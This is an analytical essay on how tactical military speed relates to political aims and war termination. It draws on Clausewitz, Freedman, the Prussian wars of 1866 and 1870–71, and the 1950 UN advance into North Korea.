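# Tactical speed and political tempo in war outcomes

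## Speed, tempo and the political purpose of war

An army can find, strike and outmanoeuvre its enemy within days, sometimes hours. But the government that sent it has to decide what it wants from the victory, win the support of allies and the legislature, offer the enemy terms and agree to stop fighting, and any of these can take months. A side can therefore win quickly on the battlefield and still fail to get what it went to war for. Napoleon took Moscow in 1812 but did not get the peace settlement he wanted. Just Security's *Clausewitz on Operation Epic Fury* (2026) finds the same mix of military success and strategic failure in the American campaign against Iran.

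Tactical speed is how quickly forces find, strike or outmanoeuvre the enemy in battle. War aims are the political conditions a government wants the war to bring about. Strategic success means achieving those aims with acceptable losses and in a form that lasts. The question is when tactical speed leads to strategic success.

### The levels of war

Soldiers and scholars usually sort what happens in a war into four levels. Suppose a government goes to war to recover a port that a neighbour seized. At the tactical level, a company of infantry takes a bridge on the coast road. At the operational level, a general combines that fight with a dozen others, and with the convoys that supply them, into a campaign that cuts the port off by land. At the strategic level, ministers and the high command decide how to use all their resources, including the fleet and the treasury, to make the neighbour give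 up the port. The political level concerns what the government wants from the war, which might be a treaty that recognises its ownership of the port, shared use of the harbour, or the end of the neighbour's regime.

Success at one of these levels does not guarantee success at the next. The company may take a bridge that the general does not need. The campaign may cut off the port, but the neighbour may still refuse to sign any agreement. The government would then hold a harbour under permanent threat and have to pay for an army to guard it.

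Tactical failure does not always lead to political failure either. In *The Age of Forever Wars*, the British strategist Lawrence Freedman (2025) gives the example of Egypt's president Anwar Sadat, who sent an army across the Suez Canal in October 1973 to create the conditions for direct talks with Israel. Israeli forces pushed the Egyptians back, but Sadat still got the talks.

### Speed and tempo

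An observer can measure one side's speed, in kilometres a day or in minutes between spotting a target and hitting it, without knowing anything about the enemy. Tempo is the rate at which one side acts over time relative to its opponent. An armoured column that covers forty kilometres a day has a high tempo against a defender who needs three days to move reserves, but hardly any advantage against one who moves them overnight. A fast force can still lose its advantage in tempo if it advances for two days, runs out of fuel and then stops for a week while the defender digs in.

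Political tempo is the rate at which governments can set aims, consult allies and legislatures, negotiate and decide to stop. It matters relative to both the enemy government's rate and the speed of one's own army. Suppose an army surrounds a neighbour's port on the fourth day of a war. The cabinet had expected three weeks of fighting and has not yet agreed with its main ally whether to demand a demilitarised coast. The commanders can wait, which gives the enemy time, or advance to the next ridge to protect the ground they have taken. If they advance, the army will be somewhere else by the time the ministers have a position, and the neighbour will be fighting for different stakes.

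The problem predates radio. In *On War* (1832), the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz observed that no commander has the authority to decide every case, so when a ruler stays away from the army, time is lost sending messages back and forth. His remedy was to seat the commander-in-chief in the cabinet and keep the cabinet close to the fighting, so that it could settle matters without serious delay. In effect, this raises the political tempo by reducing the distance messages must travel. The emperor of Austria adopted such an arrangement in 1809, as did the allied sovereigns from 1813 to 1815.

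### Clausewitz on war and policy

*On War* is the usual starting point for arguments about a battle's political value. Clausewitz wrote it after the Napoleonic Wars and died before finishing it. Most of the material relevant to speed is in Books VII and VIII, on the attack and on war plans, which he left as sketches. That is one reason readers still argue about what he meant.

Clausewitz held that political dealings between the two sides continue throughout a war, with fighting added to the other means. People commonly accept that governments go to war over political quarrels, but he thought they were mistaken to suppose that war then interrupts politics and runs by its own laws until it is over. Two states still have relations after they stop exchanging diplomatic notes. He compared war to a second language for the same political thoughts, which has a grammar of its own, though "its logic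 is not peculiar to itself".

The grammar is presumably the set of rules for fighting well, such as concentrating forces, guarding supplies and pursuing a beaten enemy. An officer can follow all of them without knowing what the war is about. The logic is whatever makes a particular battle worth fighting, and it has to come from the political aim. Even a perfectly executed encirclement can waste lives if it does not serve that aim.

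From this Clausewitz concluded that the military point of view must give way to the political one, since policy brought the war about and the war is its instrument. Political considerations shape the plan of a whole war or campaign, and often even of a battle, but not details such as posting sentries or sending out patrols. Clausewitz thought it irrational for a cabinet to ask its generals for a "purely military" plan, a view that Helmuth von Moltke, Prussia's chief of staff in the wars of 1866 and 1870–71, later disputed. The rule also requires politicians to understand what force can achieve. Clausewitz compared a statesman who expects force to do what it cannot to someone who speaks a foreign language badly and says things he does not intend.

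In Book VIII of *On War*, Clausewitz wrote that nobody should start a war without first asking what they mean to attain by it and in it. In the standard modern translation, by Michael Howard and Peter Paret, these are the political purpose and the operational objective. They determine how much force and effort the war needs, down to small details. A government that only wants its port back must take the port or something it can trade for it. A government that wants a different regime next door needs an army that can reach the capital and someone to govern afterwards. A fast advance along the coast could be enough to achieve the first purpose but would contribute little to the second.

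### Why wars seldom end with one blow

If two enemies each wanted only to overthrow the other, neither would have a reason to pause, and the war would continue without a break until one of them fell. Clausewitz described this as the pure concept of war and thought Napoleon had come close to it in practice. Most wars in history instead released their tension in small partial shocks, like two charged bodies separated by an insulator, and Clausewitz asked what acted as the insulator in war.

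Clausewitz's answer was the state itself, where war touches so many interests and people that strict reasoning from the aim cannot be carried through. Even if the person who decides on war never loses sight of its purpose, the others whose cooperation it needs will. Small demands also produce small efforts, and the enemy calculates in the same way. Allies are even less committed. Clausewitz described them as contributing thirty or forty thousand men each, as if to a business venture, and behaving as though they could lose no more than that investment.

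There are military reasons as well, since an attacking army has to rest and protect the ground it leaves behind. Clausewitz accepted that some attacks lead straight to peace but called them rare. Most, he argued, reach a point where the attacker's remaining troops are just enough to hold on and wait for peace. The outcome then depends on how long the governments take to make peace.

### The culminating point of victory

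An advance strengthens the attacker in some ways. The enemy usually loses more men, gives up depots and provinces, and may lose allies and morale. But advancing also weakens the attacker, who must besiege or watch fortresses, operate in hostile country, and bring supplies from further away each day. Other powers may come to the defender's aid, and the defender may fight harder out of fear while the winning side relaxes. Clausewitz thought that in most cases the balance shifts against the attacker as the advance continues. The culminating point of victory is the point beyond which advancing weakens the attacker's position.

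Clausewitz argued that an attacker uses up military strength to gain advantages that will be useful later, in the peace negotiations. This is worthwhile if the attacker still has some superiority when the parties make peace. An attacker who goes too far usually faces a reaction much more violent than the original attack. An army that halts deep in enemy country is also poorly placed to defend itself. Clausewitz credited a defender with four strengths: the ground, a prepared theatre of war, the support of the people, and the advantage of waiting for the other side to move. The halted invader can still use the ground, but it has no prepared theatre, faces a hostile population, and has provoked an opponent who might otherwise have stayed idle.

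Clausewitz argues that a competent general can go past such a point without being aware of it, because reasons for restraint take time to register and the action continues in the meantime. He compares the general to a horse pulling a load uphill, which finds it easier to keep going than to stop. If this is right, speed carries a risk that is easy to overlook, because a faster advance leaves less time between the first warning signs and the point itself.

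Some of what a commander has to estimate is not military, such as whether the enemy will collapse or fight back harder, and whether other powers will be frightened off or join in. Clausewitz offered a rule of thumb that a beaten great power tends to lose its small allies while a beaten small state tends to find protectors, but he otherwise left these estimates to judgement. A foreign ministry may be better placed than a military headquarters to make them, but only if someone consults it in time.

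### The case for speed

Clausewitz nevertheless favored speed in a war that aims to overthrow the enemy. Book VIII gives two principles for such a war, to concentrate and to act as swiftly as possible. He argued that surprise at the start is almost the only advantage an attacker has. Every pause gives the enemy a chance to recover, find new resolve or obtain foreign help, and an army that has had to halt rarely manages a second advance. His cautionary example was Austria in the Seven Years' War, which pursued its aims so comfortably and prudently that it completely failed to achieve them.

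The purpose of the war resolves the apparent conflict between this and the culminating point. When the aim is total overthrow, Clausewitz wanted the commander to accept growing weakness as long as the enemy would fall first. When the aim is smaller, the plan should lead to a place where the attacker can stop and hold. A general therefore cannot know whether to press on or halt until the government has said which of these aims it is pursuing.

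The modern case for speed also cites the strain of war at home. A country fights a short war with the soldiers and stocks it already has, and the disruption to its economy may be brief. A long war needs fresh recruits, new production, secure supply routes and continued public consent. Other things being equal, fewer weeks of fighting also mean fewer deaths, including among civilians. Freedman, a critic of short-war planning, concedes that nobody could argue for knowingly choosing a long war, and that strategists who see little prospect of a short one should arguably advise against fighting.

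A war that ends in days also gives third parties little time to ship weapons, organise sanctions or threaten to intervene. They face a fait accompli, a seizure they must either accept or fight to reverse. A short war also leaves less time for grief and sunk costs to increase each side's demands. Quick victories do happen. Israel defeated a coalition of Arab states in less than a week in June 1967, India's intervention in the Bangladesh war took 13 days in 1971, and Britain retook the Falkland Islands fairly quickly in 1982. Even a government with no wish to attack anyone has to plan for a fast opening, because its enemy may believe one would work. For this reason, American planners have given much of their attention to the first moves of a possible Chinese attack on Taiwan.

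### Freedman's short-war fallacy

People have long expected wars to be short. The Economist's *The best-laid plans*, a review of Freedman's book on the future of war, recounts that the prevailing ideal in the mid-19th century was a brief war for limited aims in which the first blow counted most. In ChinaTalk's *Lawrence Freedman Part 2*, Freedman noted that the German historian Hans Delbrück was the most prominent challenger of that assumption before 1914 and warned of wars of attrition. The world wars proved Delbrück right. Germany overran much of western Europe within weeks in 1940 but could not end the war. Japan launched a surprise attack on the United States in December 1941 and was defeated in 1945.

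Freedman (2026), in *Iran and the Forever War Trap*, defines the short-war fallacy as the belief that military and technological advantages let a state defeat an enemy through the speed, direction and ruthlessness of the initial attack. According to the 2025 essay, great powers expect their superiority to overwhelm an opponent quickly, so they overlook the limits of force and choose objectives that only a prolonged struggle could achieve, if anything could. Freedman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that their leaders "think they can win quickly and not suffer adverse consequences".

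Planning habits make the problem worse. According to Freedman, militaries tend to judge a new technology by how much it helps them win fast, and much less by whether it helps secure a durable peace. Artificial intelligence, the current example, could let commanders assess a situation, choose an option and act within seconds, but Freedman warns that the people in charge may then barely grasp what is happening.

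Planners who expect a short war also misjudge the enemy's politics, often more badly than they misjudge its army. Argentina's leaders seized the Falklands in April 1982 believing that Britain would accept the loss, and did not expect it to send a task force. Russia's leaders invaded Ukraine in 2022 assuming that Russian speakers would welcome their troops, that the government in Kyiv would fall easily and that the West would provide little of the support it had promised. These assumptions proved wrong within days. A weaker opponent may even prefer a long war, as the Taliban did in Afghanistan, where they waited for a foreign army to tire and leave.

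Freedman recommends having a workable theory of victory, with objectives that are realistic however long they take, rather than preparing for wars of indefinite length. A theory of victory is an account of how the planned fighting will bring about the political result. Modest aims help, and Freedman suggests that Russia might have done better had it concentrated on the Donbas region instead of trying to take political control of all Ukraine. The American raid on Caracas in January 2026, which abducted Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, is Freedman's example of a swift operation whose means fit its limited ends.

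This is weaker evidence against speed than the label suggests. Freedman says that since the Cold War many more wars have stalled after early successes than have ended in quick victories, but his essay gives examples rather than a count. The failures also do not show that going slower would have worked. A slower Russian invasion, for example, would not have made Ukrainians more willing to accept it.

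Clausewitz made the same point about 1812. By the figures in *On War*, some 600,000 men crossed the Niemen into Russia and about 50,000 came back. Clausewitz rejected the criticism that Napoleon had gone too fast and too far. He argued that Russia was too large to conquer and hold, so Napoleon's only hope was to reach Moscow and shake the government's nerve. Stopping in Lithuania would have meant a miserable winter on the defensive. In his view, the campaign would still have failed if 250,000 men had come home, because the Russian government stood firm and its people stayed loyal. If there was a basic error, it was choosing an aim that depended on the tsar's consent.

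The remaining part of the short-war fallacy is a serious claim about planning. Governments that expect a quick win may choose larger aims than they otherwise would and prepare less for the possibility that the enemy will not give in. Individual wars can provide evidence for or against this claim.

### Three political tasks and a test of success

A government at war has three political tasks that fast fighting cannot do for it: setting aims, negotiating and ending the war.

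Leaders start setting aims before a war begins and usually continue during it. Clausewitz observed that generals rarely decide in advance what they will conquer but leave it to events, and that the attack often carries them further than they intended. Rapid success adds to the temptation to go further, because an aim that looked ambitious can seem timid within days. Someone with authority then has to decide, while the army is still moving, whether to keep the original aim.

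Belligerents negotiate while they fight, even without formal talks. Captured ground has value because its holder can keep it or trade it. As Just Security points out in discussing the culminating point, military pressure gives leverage only if the enemy knows what it must do to make the pressure stop. The terms therefore have to be ready when the military advantage is greatest. A fast army may reach its greatest advantage in the first week, well before allies have agreed on draft terms. Bargaining theory, which treats war as a costly form of negotiation, describes this more precisely.

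War termination covers how the fighting stops and how the parties reach a settlement, including who may agree to it and who can enforce it. Napoleon held Moscow but had nobody to sign a settlement with, because the tsar would not make peace. An attack that kills or scatters the enemy's leaders in its first hours can create the same problem, since it may remove the people whose orders the enemy's troops would have obeyed. Freedman told ChinaTalk in 2023 that Russia's leaders would not have invaded Ukraine if they had used the best advice available to check whether they had a realistic plan for ending the war.

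The test of strategic success follows the three parts of its definition: aims, cost and durability. It uses the aims the government stated at the outset, because a government can later reduce its aims to match what its army achieved. The cost includes lives, money and standing with other states, and is weighed against what the aim was worth to the government. The result must also last, so a settlement that collapses within months fails the test, however complete the victory looked.

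Applying the test takes judgement. When governments announce aims for effect, or announce several at once, private records, where they exist, are a better guide than speeches. No fixed number of years separates a lasting result from a temporary one. The test also measures outcomes rather than the quality of decisions. Clausewitz thought it fair to judge a campaign by its result, but warned critics not to present that judgement as superior understanding. To fault the commander, critics would have to show that he could have seen the causes of failure at the time.

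## Prussia against Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71

Prussia defeated two great powers within five years, and each time its army broke the enemy's main forces within weeks. Austria signed preliminary peace terms 23 days after losing the battle of Königgrätz, while France fought on for almost five months after losing at Sedan. King Wilhelm I, his minister-president Otto von Bismarck, and chief of staff Helmuth von Moltke ran both wars for Prussia. The army was about equally fast in both, so its speed cannot explain why the wars ended so differently.

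### From Königgrätz to Nikolsburg

In 1866 Austria presided over the German Confederation, a loose league of German states. Bismarck wanted to push Austria out of German affairs and bring the north under Prussian control. To do that, he did not need to annex an Austrian province, take Vienna or make the emperor abdicate.

Bismarck had done much of the political work before the fighting began. *War Without Policy* (Pfitzner, 2022), a study of how the German army read Clausewitz, describes how he used friction over land that Prussia and Austria had taken from Denmark to choose the moment for war. He also made an alliance with Italy, which forced Austria to fight on two fronts, and secured French neutrality. The fighting went very quickly. In *Memorandum of the Councils of War*, a text of 1881, Moltke judged that the first eight days, from 27 June to Königgrätz on 3 July, had settled the campaign.

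Bismarck now had to hurry too. The Austrian emperor, Franz Joseph, asked Napoleon III of France to mediate and ceded Venetia to him, to be passed on to Italy. Napoleon agreed at once. Prussia had left hardly any troops on the Rhine, so if Napoleon had backed his mediation with an army, he could have undone much of what Prussia had won at Königgrätz. Within a week of the battle, Bismarck complained to his wife that he had the thankless job of pouring water into the bubbling wine and reminding people that "we do not live alone in Europe" but with three other powers that hated and envied Prussia.

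Prussian troops kept advancing during the negotiations and were fighting outside Pressburg, today's Bratislava, when a truce stopped them at noon on 22 July. Vienna was within reach. The king wanted to enter it and to take land from Austria and its ally Saxony as a reward for the victory. According to Pfitzner, Moltke and the army believed Prussia had to destroy the remaining Austrian forces and advance on Vienna before making peace. Bismarck thought both steps were unnecessary, because Prussia already had what it had gone to war for, and dangerous, because they would humiliate a country he might need later.

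Bismarck got the moderate peace he wanted. Under the preliminary peace signed at Nikolsburg on 26 July, Austria accepted the end of the German Confederation and its own exclusion from the new German order. It paid a moderate indemnity and gave up Venetia, but lost no land to Prussia. Franz Joseph kept his throne, his army and the rest of his empire, all of which he could have lost by fighting on. Strachan (2026), in *How do wars end?*, cites these terms as an example of an offer generous enough for a loser to prefer it to more war.

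Bismarck spared Austria, which could still hurt him, but Prussia annexed several smaller states. *Bismarck's War*, Porter's review of Rachel Chrastil's history of the French war, lists Hanover, Nassau, Hesse-Cassel and Frankfurt among them.

In 1879 Austria and Germany became allies. Pfitzner thinks this would almost certainly have been impossible if Prussia had occupied Vienna or imposed a crippling indemnity. That may be too strong, because by 1879 Austria had its own reasons to want an ally against Russia. But the alliance was easier to make because Austria had no lost province to recover from Germany.

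### How far to trust Bismarck's account

Most popular accounts of Nikolsburg derive from *Bismarck the Man and the Statesman*, the memoirs Bismarck composed in old age. In them, he opposes a council of war that wants to continue the campaign, which agitates the king so badly that Bismarck thinks of suicide. The Crown Prince then mediates, and the king gives way, writing a bitter note in the margin of Bismarck's memorandum.

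Bismarck's account of urging moderation in 1866 holds up in substance. His letter about the bubbling wine, which already contains the argument, dates from July 1866, long before he had a reputation to protect. The council of war he describes is less secure, because Moltke wrote a memorandum in 1881 to deny that the king had held such councils in either conflict. It is also unclear whether Moltke wanted to march on Vienna in late July even after Austria had accepted terms. Advancing before then does not show that he did, and in a letter home from Nikolsburg he opposed putting the army's gains at risk again.

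The king's role is unclear. Pfitzner attributes Bismarck's success to Wilhelm's distaste for war with a fellow German state, but in the memoirs Wilhelm is the main obstacle. Both accounts may be right, since Wilhelm could have entered the war reluctantly and still wanted a reward for winning it.

Later writers exaggerated the story. *General v. Clausewitz*, a German magazine article from the early twentieth century, says that all the soldiers, including Moltke, wanted to continue and that Bismarck alone disagreed. Even the memoirs give the Crown Prince a share of the credit. Moltke is not a neutral witness either. Die Grenzboten's *Moltkes Geschichte des deutsch-französischen Krieges*, an 1891 review of his history of the French war, quotes him as saying that piety and patriotism forbid destroying the prestige that victory had attached to certain people. The safest reading is that Bismarck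 wanted a quick and moderate peace and had to work hard to get the king to accept it. It is much less certain that Moltke led a united military party determined to reach Vienna.

### Sedan and the missing government

France declared war on Prussia in July 1870. About six weeks into the campaign, on 1 September, Moltke's forces trapped a French army at Sedan, near the Belgian border. The army surrendered the next day, and Napoleon III went into captivity with it. Other German forces had already shut France's remaining main army inside the fortress of Metz. Pfitzner considers France's military position at this point far worse than Austria's after Königgrätz.

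After Sedan, Bismarck asked the captured Napoleon III whether he would negotiate. Napoleon replied that he was a prisoner and that peace was a matter for the government in Paris. Two days later, crowds in Paris brought down the empire, and a group of republican politicians declared themselves the Government of National Defence. In 1866 Franz Joseph had stayed away from the battlefield and still had the authority to accept defeat on Austria's behalf. The victory at Sedan was so complete that it led to the capture of the one man who could have done the same for France. The killing of Iranian leaders in 2026 again raised the problem of who could accept defeat.

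The new republic's government had not been elected, and because it owed its existence to the wish to resist, it could hardly begin by giving in. German troops surrounded Paris in the second half of September. In October the interior minister, Léon Gambetta, left the city by balloon and raised several hundred thousand men in the provinces. Most had little training, but they retook Orléans in November and held it for some weeks, while irregulars attacked German supply lines. Strachan compares this resistance to the Spanish popular war against the French sixty years earlier. Much of the French nation had not accepted defeat when the emperor did, and in Strachan's account a country's government, army and people may each be ready for peace at a different time.

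The lack of a French government able to sign a peace only partly explains why the war continued after Sedan. Badsey, in *The Franco-Prussian War 1870-1871*, gives a simpler reason, which is that the two sides could not agree on terms. The negotiations are good evidence for this. Bismarck had someone to negotiate with in Jules Favre, the republic's foreign minister, who met him at Ferrières, outside Paris, less than three weeks after the battle. But Favre had announced that France would not give up an inch of its soil, and by then the Germans wanted Alsace. Bismarck also explored a deal with the remnants of the empire, through the army in Metz and the exiled empress, and that failed too. Probably no French leader in September 1870 could have signed away Alsace and stayed in power. The collapse of the government and the size of the German demand each made the other a greater obstacle to peace.

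Bismarck wrote to his son on 7 September 1870 that he wanted to let the French stew in their own juice while the Germans settled comfortably into the conquered provinces before going further. Moltke marched on Paris instead. Waiting might not have worked better, because Gambetta could then have trained his recruits in greater safety. But the march committed the Germans to a winter siege deep inside France, at the end of long supply lines. Pfitzner quotes the historian Dennis Showalter's remark that the invader was almost "conquering itself to death".

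### The quarrel at Versailles

The Prussian headquarters was at Versailles that winter, and Bismarck and Moltke clashed there over who was running the war. The generals excluded Bismarck from their councils on the ground that he was a civilian, and Pfitzner notes that Bismarck, the head of government, had to learn about military events from the newspapers.

In early December, Moltke wrote to General Trochu, governor of Paris and head of the republican government, about the German recapture of Orléans. Bismarck learned of the plan from a staff officer and assumed he would be able to speak to the king before anything was sent. He tried to have the letter stopped, but it had already gone to the outposts. In his protest to the king, which survives in *The Struggle for Civilian or Military Control of the War against France*, he objected that Paris would take any German approach as a sign that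 Germany needed a quick peace. He still had no news of the capture of Orléans, on which sending the letter depended. He asked the king to consult him in all military talks touching on politics and to let him put questions to the General Staff.

Moltke had opened a channel to the enemy, and Bismarck wanted it closed. They also defied the usual picture of a bloodthirsty soldier and a moderate politician when they disagreed over bombarding Paris. Bismarck pressed for shelling because he feared that the neutral powers would intervene if the siege dragged on. Moltke expected hunger to force the city to surrender, and pointed out that not enough heavy guns and ammunition had arrived. The bombardment began on 5 January 1871, but the quarrel continued and was at its worst about two weeks later.

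Historians have grown wary of describing the disputes between Bismarck and Moltke as civilians against soldiers. Nübel (2025), in *Bismarck*, points out that Bismarck held the rank of major general and meddled in military business as freely as Moltke did in politics. Like Förster and Nagler (2013), in *The Prussian Triangle of Leadership in the Face of a People's War*, Nübel describes a triangle of Bismarck, Moltke and King Wilhelm. Minister and general each reported directly to Wilhelm and their powers overlapped, so only he could settle disputes between them.

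Pfitzner reports that in January the king forbade Moltke to correspond with the French about terms of surrender and ordered him to keep Bismarck informed of operations. By then Favre had asked for an armistice. The historian Michael Howard, whom Pfitzner quotes, judged that the request came just in time, since a few more weeks of war would probably have driven either Bismarck or Moltke from his post.

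Sedan had left Bismarck without a French government that could bind France, and he had to help create one. The armistice of 28 January therefore also gave France three weeks to elect a national assembly with the authority to decide between war and peace. Gambetta, who wanted to fight on, resigned. The voters returned a majority for peace, and the new government under Adolphe Thiers signed preliminary terms on 26 February. That government was fragile. The Paris Commune rose against it in March, and by Badsey's account French troops were still putting down the revolt when the final treaty came into force in May.

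### Moltke's doctrine

Later in 1871 Moltke set out his side of the argument in a short essay, *On Strategy*. Pfitzner quotes the central passage in Daniel Hughes's translation. Moltke wrote that policy uses war to reach its goals and decisively influences its beginning and end. Policy may increase its demands or settle for less. Because the general cannot know which will happen, he must always aim for the highest result his means allow. In Moltke's view, strategy serves policy best this way, but "in its actions is fully independent of policy".

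There is a reasonable argument in this, since a government that has not decided what to ask for will usually have more choices if its army has won more, and a campaign that changes direction with every cabinet meeting will probably fail. Moltke also believed strongly that little can be planned. CNAS's *Moltke (the Elder) on Strategy* (2008) reproduces the passage in which he calls strategy "a system of ad hoc expedients". In Utah Digital Newspapers' *The Science of War*, an old press translation of much of the essay, he argues that no plan of operations reaches with any certainty beyond the first meeting with the enemy. Strategy must adapt to the new situation that a great battle creates.

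A great battle also changes the political situation. Moltke let the general rethink everything after each victory but expected the government to wait until the end of the war. He also left open who decides when that end has come, which was the question in dispute at Nikolsburg and Versailles.

The war of 1866 fits the doctrine only loosely. Bismarck set the terms on which it began, and Moltke directed the march into Bohemia with great freedom and won. From the first days of July, however, policy and operations overlapped, as the advance towards Vienna put pressure on Franz Joseph during the negotiations. Had Moltke then followed his own rule of pursuing the highest aim within reach, he would have taken the city. Prussia stopped short because of France and a possible future alliance with Austria, considerations that Moltke placed outside a general's business.

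The doctrine worked less well in 1870–71. Moltke achieved about as much at Sedan as any general could hope for, but the victory did not bring peace. The period in which he claimed independence then lasted almost five months, and most of what happened in it, including the shelling of Paris and the letter to Trochu, was political as well as military. In January the Crown Prince wrote in his diary that Moltke meant to carry the war into the south of France once Paris had fallen, and then dictate peace. This plan followed from his rule of pursuing the highest attainable aim, but it would have delayed the settlement that Bismarck reached within weeks.

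Moltke lost faith in quick victories. Pfitzner quotes him as saying after the war that even the greatest successes could not be expected to end fighting against France quickly. Moltke still kept the claim to independence, and his successors inherited it.

The Strategy Bridge's *Theory, Strategy, Context, and Execution* (2017) argues that Bismarck and Moltke came out of a state and an army school system that Clausewitz had helped to build, and that they applied his theory in the wars of unification. Pfitzner argues that the army never accepted political direction and that policy prevailed only when the king happened to side with Bismarck. He also notes a change to the text of *On War*. Clausewitz had advised seating the commander-in-chief in the cabinet so that the cabinet could share in his decisions, but the second edition, published in 1853, had the commander share in the cabinet's decisions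 instead. An officer who used that edition could quote Clausewitz in support of the army's independence. Pfitzner has the better case on the evidence of Versailles, because the results looked Clausewitzian but depended on one elderly king, who took until January to settle the matter.

### Was the French war still a success?

The war of 1870–71 achieved the German unification Bismarck had sought. The south German states had stayed outside Prussia's northern federation after 1866, but they joined the war against France and agreed in November 1870 to unite with the north. Wilhelm was proclaimed German emperor at Versailles on 18 January 1871. The empire lasted until 1918, long enough to count as a durable result by most definitions.

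Schake, in *Book Review Roundtable*, describes how Freedman uses Sedan to attack the idea of the decisive battle. Strachan, who also doubts that idea, lists 1866 and 1870 among the wars remembered for fulfilling the victor's policy. These judgements are compatible because Prussia achieved its aim in the war with France even though Sedan did not end it. The slow ending may have helped a little, since Bismarck negotiated the union with the southern states while their troops were still fighting beside his. If France had made peace in September, he would have had to bargain with them after the common enemy was gone.

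Germany annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine, though it had not gone to war for them. The demand grew out of the victories of August and September, and it prolonged the war because it was one of the main terms Favre could not accept. Strachan distinguishes between terminating a conflict and resolving it. The treaty of 1871 terminated the war but did not resolve the conflict, because it gave the French a new grievance.

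On the night of Sedan, Bismarck defended annexing French territory. He told a French general that the French had not forgiven Prussia for beating Austria, so they would certainly not forgive their own defeat, and Germany needed a stronger frontier against the next attack. He may have been right about French feelings, but it is less clear that the land made Germany safer. Pfitzner calls the annexed territory an inevitable target for French revenge and, although the Germans fortified it, only a short buffer in front of the Rhineland's industry.

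Thirteen years after Königgrätz, Austria was Germany's ally. France remained a potential ally for any power that fell out with Germany, and it formed an alliance with Russia in the early 1890s. Austria is the natural comparison for France, but an imperfect one, because France was stronger and prouder, and was a republic.

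## The advance into North Korea in 1950

American aims in Korea grew during the war in 1950, as Germany's had in 1870, but more quickly. Germany asked for Alsace after winning, though it had not gone to war for it. The United States entered the Korean War in June to save South Korea from an invasion. By early October, three weeks after a landing that broke the invading army, it was trying to unite the country under one government. China then intervened, and the fighting ended in July 1953 close to where it had begun.

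The United States and the Soviet Union had divided Korea along the 38th parallel in 1945. When North Korean troops crossed that line on 25 June 1950, the UN Security Council told the North to withdraw and asked member states to help the South repel the attack and restore "international peace and security in the area". General Douglas MacArthur commanded the UN force, made up mainly of Americans and South Koreans. By August the force held only the south-eastern corner of the country, around the port of Pusan.

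| Date | Fighting | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 1950 | UN troops still hold only the Pusan corner | President Harry Truman approves a policy paper, NSC 81/1 |
| 15 September | US Marines land at Inchon | MacArthur receives a summary of the policy |
| 26–29 September | UN troops retake Seoul | Truman approves orders for the north; Marshall tells MacArthur to feel "unhampered" |
| 1–3 October | South Korean troops cross the parallel | China sends a warning through India |
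| 7–9 October | American divisions begin to cross | The UN General Assembly backs a unified Korea |
| Mid-October | Chinese troops cross the Yalu river into Korea | Truman and MacArthur meet on Wake Island |
| 25 November | China attacks in force and the UN retreat begins | |
| 27 July 1953 | Fighting stops near the parallel | The commanders sign an armistice |

### The policy before Inchon

As early as mid-July, MacArthur told two visiting service chiefs that he meant to destroy the North Korean army, not just drive it back, and might need to occupy all of North Korea. The remark appears in Korean War Online's *Crossing the Parallel*, a chapter of the US Army's official history of the war.

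Some diplomats were also tempted by an advance into North Korea. In *U.S. Courses of Action in Korea*, a draft of 21 August published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States*, Allison and Emmerson (1950) called the war the first opportunity to regain territory from the Soviet bloc. They noted that neither the UN nor the United States had decided to unify Korea by force, and thought an attempt would probably bring in Soviet or Chinese troops. But they also suggested that Moscow might not risk a general war to stop a "determined and rapid effort". They were in effect hoping for a fait accompli, so speed was part of their argument for unification.

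Four days later, State Department officials agreed that UN troops should not stop at the parallel as long as the Soviet Union and China stayed out. According to the minutes, *United States Courses of Action in Korea* (Barco, 1950), they wanted South Koreans to do most of the pursuing and hoped to avoid a full American occupation. They also agreed to leave open "the question of our war aims". George Kennan, the diplomat behind the policy of containing Soviet power, thought this dangerous. He wanted only to restore the old border, according to *Containment* (American Foreign Relations). In an August memorandum held by the Truman Library, he warned that the government had no clear and generally accepted view of its objectives in Korea and was giving MacArthur too much latitude.

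The staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president on foreign and defence policy, tried to settle the matter in a draft of 1 September. Lay (1950), in *United States Courses of Action With Respect to Korea*, circulated it as NSC 81. The staff treated the destruction of the North Korean army and the unification of Korea as separate questions:

- MacArthur could receive authority to pursue the North Korean army across the parallel, provided that no major Soviet or Chinese forces had entered North Korea, and that neither power had announced that it would enter or threatened to oppose him there.
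- Existing UN resolutions did not clearly authorise unifying Korea by force, so this needed UN approval first. Occupying the north also needed the president's explicit approval.
- Only Korean troops could operate near the Chinese and Soviet borders.

The staff added that final decisions were impossible for now because they depended on what Moscow and Beijing did, what allies would accept, and the risk of general war.

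The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, objected to the assumption of Truman's closest advisers that the front would settle near the parallel. The chiefs expected to break the North Korean army south of it and then let South Korean troops hunt down what was left on both sides. The final paper, NSC 81/1, included their views, and Truman approved it on 11 September.

### From Inchon to the parallel

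On 15 September the Marines easily took Inchon, the port of Seoul, about 180 miles behind the main North Korean army. The North Koreans around Pusan fought on for about a week, apparently unaware of the landing, then began a withdrawal that turned into a rout. By 26 September American troops held the key points of Seoul, and the forces from Pusan and Inchon had met. Three days later MacArthur formally returned the capital to South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee.

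Officials in Washington took 16 days to turn NSC 81/1 into orders. A change of defence secretary probably caused part of the delay, since Louis Johnson resigned on 12 September and George Marshall took over on the 21st. The Joint Chiefs sent Marshall a draft directive on the 25th, and he held it until the State Department agreed. On 27 September General Charles Bolte, the Army's head of operations, urgently asked for permission to cross the 38th parallel because of the "rapidity" of the advance. He feared that a pause there would let the North Koreans retreat in good order. Truman approved the directive before Bolte's request reached the Army's chief of staff.

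MacArthur therefore had his orders in time. But the approaching army had given officials a deadline, and Bolte asked how soon permission could arrive. Officials needed more than a few days to consider the separate question of whether crossing was still wise now that the enemy had collapsed and China was making threats.

The directive that the Joint Chiefs sent MacArthur on 27 September repeated the conditions of NSC 81/1. It also required him to look for signs of Chinese or Soviet intervention, submit his plans for approval and leave the question of who would govern the north to the UN. Marshall then read press reports that General Walton Walker, who led the Eighth Army, would halt at the parallel to wait for permission. An announced halt might have forced UN members into a vote on the crossing, which they wanted to avoid. On 29 September Marshall told MacArthur to feel "unhampered tactically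 and strategically" in going north. He was probably trying to prevent an awkward announcement, not to cancel the directive's conditions. MacArthur interpreted the message as broadly as possible, replying that until the enemy gave in, "I regard all of Korea open for our military operations".

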